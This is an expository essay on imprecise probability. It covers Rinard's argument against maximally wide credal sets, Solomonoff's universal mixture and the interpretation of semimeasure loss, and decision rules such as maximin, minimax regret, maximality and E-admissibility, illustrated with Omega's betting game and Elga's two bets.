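Several philosophers recommend that when an agent has no relevant evidence about a proposition, her probabilities for it should range over the whole interval from 0 to 1. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that this is a mistake. In her example, Candace will draw a marble from each of two urns. Candace is certain that the first contains only green marbles, and she knows nothing about the colors in the second, the mystery urn. She should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the mystery urn. Rinard assumes that an agent is definitely more confident of one outcome than another only if every distribution in her set makes the former more probable. Then no distribution in Candace's set can give a green marble from the mystery urn a probability of 1, so her probabilities for that outcome cannot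 cover the whole interval.

Leaving out only the endpoints does not help. Rinard adds a third urn that contains a million marbles, all green except one. Candace should give green a probability of exactly 0.999999 for this urn, so she is nearly certain of it, but she is far from certain of green from the mystery urn. Every distribution in her set must therefore give green from the mystery urn a probability below 0.999999, which rules out infinitely many values just below 1. Rinard also argues that in some cases an agent with the widest set could never learn from experience.

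Walley also represents belief by a set of desirable gambles, which answers part of the first argument. The set contains the gambles an agent would accept, and always includes those that might win and cannot lose. Suppose Candace holds a ticket that pays out if the mystery marble is green, and can swap it for the same kind of ticket on the all-green urn. The swap cannot make her worse off, and it makes her better off if the mystery marble is not green. She can therefore definitely prefer the all-green urn even if her credal set includes a probability of 1 that the mystery marble is green. This answer fails for the third urn, because the swap would make her worse off if she drew the one white marble there and the mystery marble was green.

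For the third urn, the prices are a better guide to how much is at stake. With the widest set, Candace would pay nothing for a ticket on the mystery urn and up to 0.999999 for a ticket worth 1 on the third urn, so her prices already reflect a large difference between the two. She only lacks a definite reason to accept a direct swap, because its lower expectation is 0.999999 − 1, or minus one millionth. If the tickets were worth $10,000, she would accept the swap for any compensation above one cent. Rinard can reply that a rational person should not need the cent, and on her definition of confidence she is right. She acknowledges that her conclusion depends on that definition, and leaves open whether the widest set is defensible under another interpretation.

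Rinard also examines the reasons for choosing the widest set. One is that without evidence, nothing justifies excluding any value. She answers that a lack of evidence is itself a reason not to be nearly certain. Another is that the objective chance of green might be any number, for all Candace knows. She answers with an example from James Joyce, a philosopher who otherwise defends wide sets. A fair coin decides whether someone draws from an urn of only blue balls or an urn of only red ones. Once the coin has landed, the chance of blue is either 0 or 1, but the sensible probability for blue is 1/2.

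Any narrower interval needs exact endpoints, and these seem as arbitrary as the single exact probability that imprecise models were meant to avoid. Rinard's solution is to interpret an interval as only ruling out the numbers outside it. If Candace's interval for green is 0.00001 to 0.99999, we learn that no number outside it is her degree of belief, but nothing about the numbers inside it. Several intervals can then describe her correctly, some more informatively than others. Lyon (2017) likewise treats credal sets as models of vague belief, and considers how this affects the objection about learning.

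Rinard's argument is a problem for an agent that starts with no evidence, which must either exclude some probabilities before observing anything or accept that it will not always prefer a nearly certain bet to one it knows nothing about. The argument does not affect the weather agent or someone facing Ellsberg's urn, because their evidence supplies bounds on the probabilities.

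## Semimeasures: beliefs that do not add up to one

Ray Solomonoff, who published a theory of universal prediction in 1964, also considered an agent that starts with no evidence. He used every program as a hypothesis so that the agent could learn any pattern a computer can produce. Some programs stop producing output, so the agent's probabilities add up to less than one, which makes its belief imprecise even though nobody has chosen an interval.

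### Why the list of hypotheses includes programs that stop

The task is to predict the bits of a sequence one at a time. A belief gives each finite string x a number ν(x), the probability that the sequence starts with x. An ordinary probability distribution over infinite sequences, or measure, gives the empty string a probability of 1. It also satisfies ν(x0) + ν(x1) = ν(x), because a sequence that starts with x must continue with either 0 or 1. After x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is ν(x1)/ν(x).

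A measure is computable if a program can calculate each of its probabilities to any desired accuracy. There are only countably many programs, so we can form a mixture that gives every computable measure a positive weight. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that this mixture has a grain of truth for every computable environment, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem its forecasts merge with the truth in all of them.

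But no program can calculate these forecasts. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program produced forecasts that converge on every computable sequence. We could then build a new sequence by running the program at each step and writing down a bit that it gives a probability of at most 1/2. This procedure is itself a program, so the new sequence is computable, but the forecasts never converge on it.

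We cannot approximate the mixture by working through a list of exactly the computable measures, because no program can print such a list. The reason is easiest to see with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list exactly the computable functions that give an answer for every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and give an answer for every input, yet it would differ from every function on the list. This contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that give no answer for some inputs, because fₙ(n) may then not exist.

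An algorithm can easily list all programs, for example by going through every possible text in a programming language. But no algorithm can remove exactly those that will stop giving answers at some point. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may print something on the next one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore conclude that an approximation of Solomonoff's method has to keep every program.

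### How a program loses probability

A program that reads random coin flips and prints bits it never erases can act as a probabilistic hypothesis. We write ν(x) for the probability that its output starts with the string x.

Suppose a program begins by reading one coin flip. On heads, it copies all later flips to its output. On tails, it runs forever and prints nothing. Its output starts with 1 only if the first flip is heads and the second gives a 1, so the string 1 has probability 1/4. The string 0 also has probability 1/4. Every output, even an empty one, starts with the empty string, so the empty string has probability 1. But the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to only 1/2.

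This ν is a semimeasure, which means that the empty string has a probability of at most 1 and that ν(x0) + ν(x1) is at most ν(x) for every string x. The semimeasure loss at x is the difference,

L(x) = ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1).

In the example, the loss is 1/2 at the empty string and zero everywhere else. For instance, the string 1 has probability 1/4, and its continuations 10 and 11 have probability 1/8 each. A program that halts on tails would produce the same semimeasure as one that loops.

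Probabilities that arise in this way are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate them from below but may not be able to compute how close the approximation is. To approximate ν(x), we can run the program for t steps on every possible sequence of t coin flips and calculate the fraction of runs whose output already starts with x. As t grows, this fraction never falls, and it approaches ν(x). We may not know how close it is, because runs that have printed only part of x, or nothing, might still print the rest. In the example, we can see from the code that the tails branch will never print anything, but there is no general method for detecting this. According to Sterkenburg, programs of this kind produce all the lower semicomputable semimeasures and no others.

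### Solomonoff's mixture and its guarantees

Solomonoff's universal mixture M is a weighted average of all lower semicomputable semimeasures,

M(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x).

The usual weight is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. These lengths depend on the programming language, and Sterkenburg stresses that switching languages can change the probability of a given sequence by any factor.

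M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure because we can list all the programs and approximate each one from below. It therefore belongs to the class it averages, unlike the mixture of computable measures. Its loss is positive at every string, because for each string some programs print it and then stop.

Since M(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, it is at least as large as any one of them. So M(x) ≥ w(ν) × ν(x) for every hypothesis ν and every string x, a property called dominance. Taking logarithms shows that M's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of ν by at most K(ν) bits on any sequence. Unlike the bound for Laplace's rule, this one does not grow with the length of the sequence, and the hypotheses include every computable predictor.

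Solomonoff also proved a bound on M's errors. If the sequence comes from a computable measure μ, M's expected squared errors over the infinite future add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, 2011). If that program has 1,000 bits, the bound is about 693 plus the constant. Ignoring the constant, the expected number of steps on which M's forecast is off by more than 0.1 is then at most about 70,000, however long the sequence runs.

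The error bound still requires realizability, because μ has to be computable and therefore one of the hypotheses. The dominance bound holds for any sequence, but like other agnostic guarantees it is only as good as the best rival, and each rival has to forecast every bit.

No bounded agent can use M exactly. M's forecasts are ratios such as M(x1)/M(x), and as the approximations of both numbers rise, the ratio may go up or down. The computed ratio converges to the right forecast, but the agent can never tell how large the remaining error is or whether the current estimate is too high or too low. By Putnam's argument, any computable substitute must fail on some computable sequence.

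Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure how much an approximation can increase prediction error, using a mixture of computable measures only. Suppose a predictor's total expected logarithmic loss, on data drawn from the mixture, is η bits higher than the mixture's own. In an environment with prior weight w, its total squared error can then be larger by an amount of the order of η/w. If η is 0.001 and w is 2^(−20), that is about 1,000, whereas the corresponding term for the exact mixture is about 20. The extra error comes from strings that are very unlikely under the mixture but certain in one environment. Bad forecasts after such a string barely raise the expected loss under the mixture, but they greatly increase the error in that environment. If environments are drawn from the prior, the average extra error is of the order of η.

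A universal predictor may not have to be a semimeasure. No program can list exactly the computable measures, but one may be able to approximate their mixture in the limit. *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, a post that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a method developed with Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. The method runs each program in stages and treats its output so far as constraints on the probabilities of strings. At every stage, a fixed rule fills in the remaining probabilities to make a proper measure. If the program computes a measure, the constraints eventually determine it. If the program gets stuck or its output becomes contradictory, only finitely many constraints remain, and the method keeps the measure that the rule produces from them.

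If this proof is right, semimeasures result from requiring probabilities to be approximable *from below*, and an agent that drops this requirement can have probabilities that add up to one. It would not lose much, because M's forecasts are not approximable from below either. Sterkenburg likewise asks why someone who accepts an incomputable predictor would not prefer the plain mixture of computable measures.

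### Where the missing probability goes

Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem assigns all of the missing probability to sequences that end. If a semimeasure ν gives the empty string probability 1, there is exactly one probability measure P on the set of finite and infinite sequences such that ν(x) is the P-probability of all sequences that start with x, including x itself. The probability that the sequence ends right after x is P(x) = L(x).

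By definition, ν(x) = L(x) + ν(x0) + ν(x1), and we can split ν(x0) and ν(x1) in the same way. After n rounds, ν(x) equals the losses found so far plus the sum of ν over the continuations n bits longer than x. Each loss L(y) becomes the probability of the finite sequence y, and the limit of the remaining sum as n grows becomes the probability of the infinite sequences that start with x. In the coin-flip example, P gives probability 1/2 to the empty sequence and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the infinite sequences.

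One interpretation takes P literally, so the loss is the chance that the sequence ends. Some researchers have read this as a chance of death for an agent that interacts with an environment. Sterkenburg objects that the framework is supposed to be general because we can encode any prediction problem in bits, so we could encode the end of the world too. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal account of the research behind Wyeth and Hutter's paper, points out that the loss tends to occur after strings with short descriptions, and many of these strings have nothing to do with the destruction of the agent or anything else. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death.

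The other interpretation is that another bit will come, but some of the programs have no forecast for it. M is then a practical way to pool their forecasts, and an agent can use it without believing any of the programs is true. Sterkenburg doubts this interpretation too, and regards the semimeasure mainly as a formal device for getting a class that contains its own universal member. That fairly describes why theorists introduced it, but the idea of a missing forecast matches what the programs do. It also suits a bounded agent, whose observations usually continue after one of its models has broken down.

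### A credal set made of missing forecasts

If the loss represents missing forecasts, a semimeasure is a belief function on infinite sequences. L(x) is the mass on the set of all infinite sequences that start with x, because a program that prints x and stops supports x but no particular continuation. The rest of the mass lies on individual infinite sequences, as in an ordinary measure. Wyeth and Hutter do not use the term "belief function", but their formula for extending ν from strings to other events adds up the mass inside each event, as a belief function does.

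The core consists of all the probability measures we can obtain by distributing each loss L(x) among the continuations of x, in any proportions. In the example, every measure in the core gives the strings 0 and 1 a probability of at least 1/4 each, and the 1/2 lost at the start can go to any infinite sequences.

| What happens to the lost half | Probability that the first bit is 1 |
|---|---|
| All of it goes to sequences that start with 0 | 1/4 |
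| It divides evenly | 1/2 |
| All of it goes to sequences that start with 1 | 3/4 |

This core is a contamination model, with a fair coin as the best guess and δ = 1/2. A bet that pays 10 if the first bit is 1 therefore has a lower expectation of 2.5 and an upper expectation of 7.5. For long strings, the range extends much further above the best guess than below it. The probability that the first ten bits are all 1 is 1/1024 for a fair coin, but in this core it may be anything from 1/2048 to slightly more than 1/2.

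Solomonoff wanted probabilities that add up to one, so he normalized the mixture. After each string x, the normalized forecast for a bit b is ν(xb)/(ν(x0) + ν(x1)), which keeps the ratio between the two bits' probabilities and makes them add up to one. In the example, the first bit is 1 with probability 1/2. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the normalized measure never gives a string less probability than the original semimeasure does. The same then holds for every other event, so the normalized measure is always in the core.

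Another way to pick one is to normalize each program's forecasts before averaging them. The semimeasure itself gives no reason to prefer 1/2 to 0.3 in the example, because the branch that printed nothing gave no forecast. Normalization therefore has to be justified by how well it predicts.

### Learning the predictable bits

Suppose that a sequence has even-numbered bits that each repeat the bit before, while its odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. It might begin 11 00 00 11 00. The sequence as a whole is not computable, so Solomonoff's error bound does not apply, although every second bit is easy to predict. Many practical tasks have this structure. For example, a program that learns to recognize handwritten letters must predict the correct label for each image, but not which image comes next.

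Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the normalized mixture learns such patterns. Their result covers any computable rule that, after each string, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions and all of them are correct, then the normalized probability of the correct bit converges to 1 at the predicted positions, whatever the other bits are.

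The proof compares the weight of programs that print the history so far and then the wrong bit with the weight of those that print the right bit. A program that prints the wrong bit breaks the rule, which we can detect by running it and checking its output. We can therefore stop it at its first violation, turning it into a program that prints one finite string and stops. Let m(x) be the total weight of programs that print exactly x and stop. The weight behind the wrong bit is then at most a constant times m of the string that ends in the wrong bit. Flipping the last bit of a string barely changes its complexity, so this weight is also at most a constant times m of the correct string. A theorem by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, unpublished at the time, shows that m(x)/M(x) tends to zero along every infinite sequence, so the weight behind the wrong bit becomes negligible compared with the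 weight behind the right one.

Without normalization, M can fail to converge even for the copying rule. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence that follows the rule, but on which M's probability for the correct bit at even positions does not tend to 1. The missing probability belongs to programs that have stopped, not to the wrong bit.

The construction uses strings after which M loses almost all its probability. For a given n, it starts with the empty string and approximates M from below. Whenever the approximation shows that one of the two continuations has a probability above 2^(−n), the string is extended with the other bit. Each extension excludes more than 2^(−n) of the available probability, so the process must end. Neither continuation of the final string then has a probability above 2^(−n), but the string itself has a probability at least of the order of 1/n², because the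 procedure that produces it needs only n. For n = 30, and leaving constants aside, M therefore gives the two possible next bits a combined probability of less than two in a million after this string. Joining such strings together and doubling every bit produces a sequence that obeys the copying rule and on which a sizeable loss keeps recurring at the predictable positions.

Suppose that M assigns probability 0.30 to the correct bit and 0.01 to the wrong one, and loses the remaining 0.69. Normalization raises the forecast for the correct bit to 0.30/0.31, or about 0.97. If we instead let the lost mass go to either bit, the probability of the correct bit ranges from 0.30 to 0.99. That interval is valid but much too wide for an agent that could have noticed the pattern. Normalization does better here because it relies only on the programs that still make forecasts. M's failure affects only the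 confidence of its forecast. Normalization does not change the ratio of the two probabilities, so an agent that predicts the more probable bit does equally well with M or its normalized version.

Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the result extends to random patterns, such as a rule that each even bit repeats its predecessor with probability 0.9. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that it does for a different predictor, one with access to a reflective oracle. When a program may fail to print its next bit, the oracle chooses a probability for that bit from the range the loss allows, which is 1/4 to 3/4 for the first bit in the coin-flip example. Every hypothesis then becomes a proper measure, and the predictor is itself one of the hypotheses.

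This allows a hypothesis to follow a rule wherever the rule applies and to copy the predictor's forecast everywhere else. The predictor dominates this hypothesis, and the two differ only on the bits that the rule covers, so the dominance bound limits the predictor's total error on exactly those bits. The same argument works for a rule that only puts the next bit's probability between two computable bounds. As long as the true probability stays within the bounds, the predictor's distance from the permitted interval almost surely tends to zero, and the expected sum of the squared distances has a finite limit that depends on the length of the program needed to compute the bounds. For Solomonoff's ordinary mixture, the case of random patterns is still open.

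### How much misspecification the loss covers

The copying rule leaves every odd bit open and determines every even one. The credal set of all distributions that obey the rule expresses this, but no semimeasure can, because a program that stops printing never resumes. If the first bit may be anything, both "0" and "1" must have a lower probability of 0. All the mass is then lost at the empty string, so the core contains every distribution, including those that violate the rule. Semimeasures can therefore represent a model that stops predicting after a certain time, but not one that abstains on some bits and predicts later ones.

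The loss also doesn't measure how wrong the hypotheses are. A program that keeps printing causes no loss, however bad its forecasts. Laplace's rule, for example, has no loss even on the doubling blocks.

A credal set protects an agent if it contains the true distribution, but M's core can exclude the true distribution even in environments that M can learn. Suppose the true sequence consists only of zeros. The true probability that it starts with 1 is zero, but M gives this string a positive probability, so the true distribution lies outside the core. In fact, the core contains no computable measure. Such a measure would give every string at least as much probability as M does, so it would also dominate all the hypotheses. It would then learn every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument shows is impossible. The lower expectations over M's core are therefore not guaranteed bounds on what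 the agent will earn.

Learning protects the agent in a computable environment. M's forecasts for both possible bits converge to the true probabilities, so the proportion of probability lost at each step almost surely shrinks to zero. A loss that stays large is therefore evidence that the environment is not computable. But programs can keep making wrong forecasts about an incomputable environment without ever stopping, so a small loss is not evidence that the environment is computable.

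The imprecision is more useful for an agent with limited time, which cannot wait to find out whether a slow program will ever print its next bit. After a limited number of steps, the agent's approximations of M are too low, so they form a semimeasure with a wider core that contains M's. More computation narrows this set, though the agent never knows how close it is to M's core. The set also allows any output from a slow program, even when the program's code or its relation to other programs would support a good guess. For this reason, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* suggests that logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, would handle unfinished computations much better.

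## How to choose when expected values are ranges

An agent with a credal set can calculate a lower and an upper expectation for every option, but these ranges often overlap, so the agent needs a further rule to choose. Suppose it knows only that an event's probability p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Option A pays 10 if the event happens, B pays 10 if it does not, and C pays 4 for certain. The expected value of A is 10p and that of B is 10(1 − p), so both range from 3 to 7, while C is worth exactly 4. A Bayesian with a single value of p would never choose C, because for any p, either A or B has an expected value of at least 5.

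### Rules that score each option

Maximin picks the option with the highest lower expectation. That is C, because A and B could each be worth only 3.

Hurwicz's rule uses the upper expectation as well as the lower. The agent picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and scores each option by w times its lower expectation plus (1 − w) times its upper expectation. With w = 1, this is maximin. Here A and B each score 7 − 4w and C scores 4, so the agent prefers C only if w is above 3/4. The weight measures the agent's caution, and the credal set doesn't determine it.

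Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest. An option's regret at a given p is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option for that p. A's largest regret is 4, at p = 0.3, where A is worth 3 and B is worth 7. B's largest regret is also 4, and C's is 3, so this rule picks C too.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) stresses that maximin and minimax regret agree only in special cases. If B is not available, maximin still picks C, but minimax regret now picks A. The best alternative to A at p = 0.3 is then C, so A's largest regret is only 1, while C's is still 3. An agent that follows minimax regret would prefer A to C, but switch to C when B is also available, even though it doesn't choose B. A defender can say that B adds a new opportunity to miss, but it is still odd for an option the agent rejects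 to reverse its choice between the other two.

### Rules that only exclude options

Maximality excludes an option if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. E-admissibility keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.

Maximality permits C, because C is worth more than A at p = 0.3 and more than B at p = 0.7. Maximality compares options in pairs, so C can be better than each rival at a different p. E-admissibility excludes C, because C is not better than both A and B at any single p. Both rules permit A and B.

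*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) also considers a weaker rule, interval dominance, which excludes an option only if its whole range of expected values lies below another's. In its example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. One option pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails. Their expected values range from 1.12 to 2.8 and from about 0.93 to 2.78. Interval dominance keeps both options because these ranges overlap, but maximality excludes the second because the first has a higher expected value at every possible probability of heads, which an agent can't tell from the ranges alone.

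Apart from ties, maximality always permits a maximin choice, because any option that was better under every distribution would also have a higher lower expectation. But a maximin choice may not be E-admissible, as C shows. Troffaes adds that maximality and E-admissibility permit fewer options as the credal set shrinks, so the number of permitted options reflects how much the agent knows. Maximin usually picks a single option even if the agent knows nothing. But a rule that permits several options leaves the agent with more to decide. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that maximality and E-admissibility need an extra selection step before an agent can use them to put a single value on new information.

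None of these rules makes an agent averse to risks whose probabilities it knows. An option that gains 20 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01 has an expected value of 9.8, so an agent following any of these rules prefers it to a guaranteed 4. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) makes this point about current machine learning methods, where rules such as maximin protect against ignorance of the true distribution but may still allow a known and severe risk.

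### Tossing a coin to decide

Suppose the agent may also toss a fair coin and take A on heads and B on tails. Whether or not the event happens, the agent has an even chance of winning 10, so its expected payoff is 5 for every p. Adding this option changes what most of the rules recommend.

| Rule | Choice among A, B and C | Choice with the coin toss added |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | C | The coin toss |
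| Hurwicz, w = 0.9 | C | The coin toss |
| Hurwicz, w = 0.4 | A or B | A or B |
| Minimax regret | C | The coin toss |
| Maximality | A, B or C | A, B or the coin toss |
| E-admissibility | A or B | A, B or the coin toss |

Maximality now excludes C, because the coin toss is worth more under every distribution. In general, maximality and E-admissibility agree for an agent that can randomize over its options in any proportions. If no mixture of options is better than a given option under every distribution, then by the minimax theorem there is a single distribution under which no option is better than the given one.

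The agent can rely on the expected value of 5 only if the event has the same probability whichever way the coin lands. If the environment can react to the coin or predict it, the probability could be 0.3 whenever the agent takes A and 0.7 whenever it takes B. The coin toss is then worth only 3, and C is better. A bounded agent usually gets its random numbers from a program, so randomizing is safe only if the environment can't predict the program's output.

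The agent also has to act on the coin's result. Once the coin has selected A, A's lower expectation is 3 again, so an agent that reapplied maximin would switch to C.

Mixing options raises the lower expectation only if they do badly under different distributions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* discusses a planner who chooses between two medical treatments and knows only a separate range for each. Suppose the first cures between 40% and 60% of patients and the second between 20% and 90%. Both cure rates may be at their lowest together, so a planner using maximin gives everyone the first treatment. A planner who uses minimax regret and must treat all patients alike picks the second, because it can fall at most 40 percentage points short of the first, while the first can fall 50 points short of the second. If the planner can divide the patients, minimizing the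 largest regret means giving 5/9 of them the second treatment, which reduces that regret to about 22 points.

### The axioms behind maximin

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, final version 1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave six axioms for preferences that make an agent choose as if by maximin. In their model, each option gives a lottery with known probabilities in every state of the world. Mixing two options means mixing their lotteries state by state, just as the coin toss mixes A and B.

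- Weak order: the agent can rank any two options, and its rankings are transitive.
- Certainty-independence: the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for any h that gives the same lottery in every state.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f gives at least as good a lottery as g in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
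- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, then any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all options.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if, for some utility function, it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some non-empty, closed and convex set of distributions. The sixth axiom makes the set unique.

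The theory departs from expected utility in its certainty-independence axiom, which requires h to be constant. The standard independence axiom allows h to be any option. The agent above is indifferent between A and B, so with h = B, standard independence would require it to be indifferent between an even mixture of A and B and B itself. But to a maximin agent the mixture is worth 5 and B only 3. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the standard axiom does not account for hedging. Their version avoids the problem because a constant h cannot hedge anything. For example, an even mixture of C with either A or B has a lower expectation of 3.5. Uncertainty aversion makes the agent welcome hedges rather than avoid them. It is compatible with expected utility, where a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either.

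The theorem describes a pattern of choice and does not prove that anyone should follow it. The set of distributions also may not be what the agent believes. Consider an agent that thinks the probability p of an event lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and follows Hurwicz's rule with w = 3/4. It values a bet of 1 on the event at 3/4 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 0.7 = 0.4, and a bet of 1 against it at 0.4 too. As long as payoffs depend only on this event, it chooses exactly like a maximin agent that thinks p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. We cannot tell from their choices which agent knows more and which is more cautious.

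### When Omega picks the question

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* supports maximin with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and its opponent, picks one question to ask. The opponent may bet yes, bet no, or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

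Bob is a Bayesian who treats Omega's choice of question as independent of the answers. He thinks he has an even chance of being right, so a bet seems to be worth 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, and he accepts. But if Bob would get either of the two questions wrong, Omega asks him one he would get wrong. Bob therefore wins only if he would have been right on both, which has probability 1/4. His expected payoff is 1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475 per round.

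Ingrid's credal set contains every way in which Omega's choice of question could depend on the answers. For example, if she plans to bet yes on both questions, one distribution in her set has Omega ask a question whose answer is no whenever at least one of the answers is no. Every betting plan has a lower expectation of −0.475 for the same reason. Declining is worth 0, so she declines.

Bob's bets are not quite a Dutch book, as the essay calls them, because a Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and Bob wins a quarter of the rounds. Omega also has information that Bob lacks, and anyone can lose money to a better-informed bookmaker. Still, Bob can't correct his mistake just by giving up independence. If he keeps a single joint distribution for the answers and Omega's choice, and it does not depend on how he will bet, then either yes or no has a probability of at least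 1/2 whichever question Omega asks. One of the two bets therefore always seems to be worth at least 0.05. To decline, Bob needs a model in which Omega's choice depends on how he is going to bet.

The essay says that Bob would then have to accept an odd causal structure. But the structure is simply the one in the story. Bob's habits let Omega predict his bets, and the prediction determines the question. His bet does not change the answer to either question. A Bayesian who expects this, and who evaluates his whole plan for betting in advance, gets −0.475 for every plan and declines like Ingrid. This hypothesis is short and does not require a simulation of Omega. The game therefore refutes Bob's model but not Bayesianism. (A Bayesian who considers the bet only after hearing the question may still accept it, a difficulty that also arises in Newcomb's problem.)

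Ingrid's advantage is that she does not have to guess what Omega is doing. However, she also declines if Omega picks its questions at random, and so gives up 0.05 per round. Her caution also depends on what Omega can predict. If she could bet by tossing a coin whose result Omega could not predict, she would be right half the time whatever it asked, and playing would be the maximin choice.

### Elga's two bets

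*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities, because there is no good rule for how an agent without them should act. In its example of thin evidence, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Suppose your probability that the next object is toothpaste ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone tells you about two bets, then offers them to you in quick succession.

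| | Toothpaste | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | −10 | +15 |
| Second bet | +15 | −10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |

You care only about money, and your beliefs will not change between the offers. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5, so Elga thinks it is irrational to reject both. An agent with an exact probability for toothpaste never does, because the first bet is favorable if that probability is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4, so at least one is always favorable. With your range of probabilities, the first bet is worth between −5 and 12.5 and the second between −7.5 and 10. Because both ranges include negative values, maximality permits you to reject either bet, so you may reject both if you consider them one at a time.

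Elga then considers rules that would prevent this. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 0.45, but then you would value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45, and he sees no reason to object to exact probabilities if you accept exact prices. Rejecting the first bet could narrow your range to between 0.6 and 0.8, but that would change your opinion about the bag without new evidence. Or you could plan to take the second bet if you reject the first. Elga objects that the second bet has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered you the first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

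Several philosophers replied to Elga, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler and, separately, Sahlin and Weirich pointed out that one kind of rule, maximin with foresight, forbids rejecting both bets. If you take the first bet, you will also want the second, since holding both guarantees 5 while the first alone has a lower expectation of −5. If you reject the first, you will also reject the second, because its lower expectation is −7.5, and end up with nothing. You can foresee all this, so you take the first bet. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that maximin escapes his argument, but noted that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

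Defenders of more permissive rules deny that rejecting both bets is always irrational. Levi accepts that his own rule can permit it, and thinks that requiring an agent to use the same distribution for both choices is too rigid. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a faulty decision rule would not make imprecise probabilities a faulty model of belief. Choosing between goods that cannot be ranked raises similar problems, but that does not show that no such goods exist.

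The permissive rules have a real weakness if an agent applies them to each choice in isolation, because they allow it to reject both bets even though accepting both is better under every distribution. An agent can avoid this by applying maximality to whole plans, which excludes rejecting both, but it then has to remember its plan and follow it. Elga argues that rationality cannot require this of someone who cares only about money, but his argument still allows such a person to do it, and it is a modest demand on a bounded agent. Elga's conclusion concerns perfectly rational agents, and he says that his argument does not threaten theories of how a less than ideal agent should act on imprecise probabilities.

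### Whether ignorance calls for pessimism

If the credal set is very wide, maximin can make an agent paralyzed or reckless. With the widest set, the lower expectation of an option is its worst possible payoff. The agent then refuses any gamble that might lose a cent, however large the possible gain. If every action might end in the same disaster, maximin ranks careful and careless actions equally. The agent will even accept a certain loss of 999 to avoid an option that loses 1,000 in one conceivable case and nothing otherwise.

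A somewhat narrower set avoids these results. Suppose the agent's best guess gives the conceivable case a probability of 0.01, and it uses a contamination model with δ = 0.1. The second option then has a lower expectation of 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −109, far better than −999. Options with the same worst payoff are ranked by the best guess. The absurd choices therefore come from combining maximin with near-total ignorance, and an agent that uses maximin needs hypotheses that rule out some probability distributions.

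Kosoy defends maximin and uses it in her theory, infra-Bayesianism. The argument for it is that if the credal set contains the true distribution, an action's expected value is at least its lower expectation, and maximin chooses the action for which this guaranteed minimum is highest. The upper expectation is not guaranteed. Maximin leads Ingrid to decline, for example, even if she doesn't believe that Omega is hostile, because nothing she knows rules it out.

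In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth sees "no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic" even under Knightian uncertainty, but he suggests a possible technical reason. Solomonoff's universal mixture gives weight to every program, including a short one that behaves normally until some simple string appears and then produces the worst possible observations for the agent. If such a program can compute what is worst, the mixture gives the worst case substantial probability after that string. But if a program can compute what is best, the same argument applies to the best case, and the agent would behave more as if it followed Hurwicz's rule.

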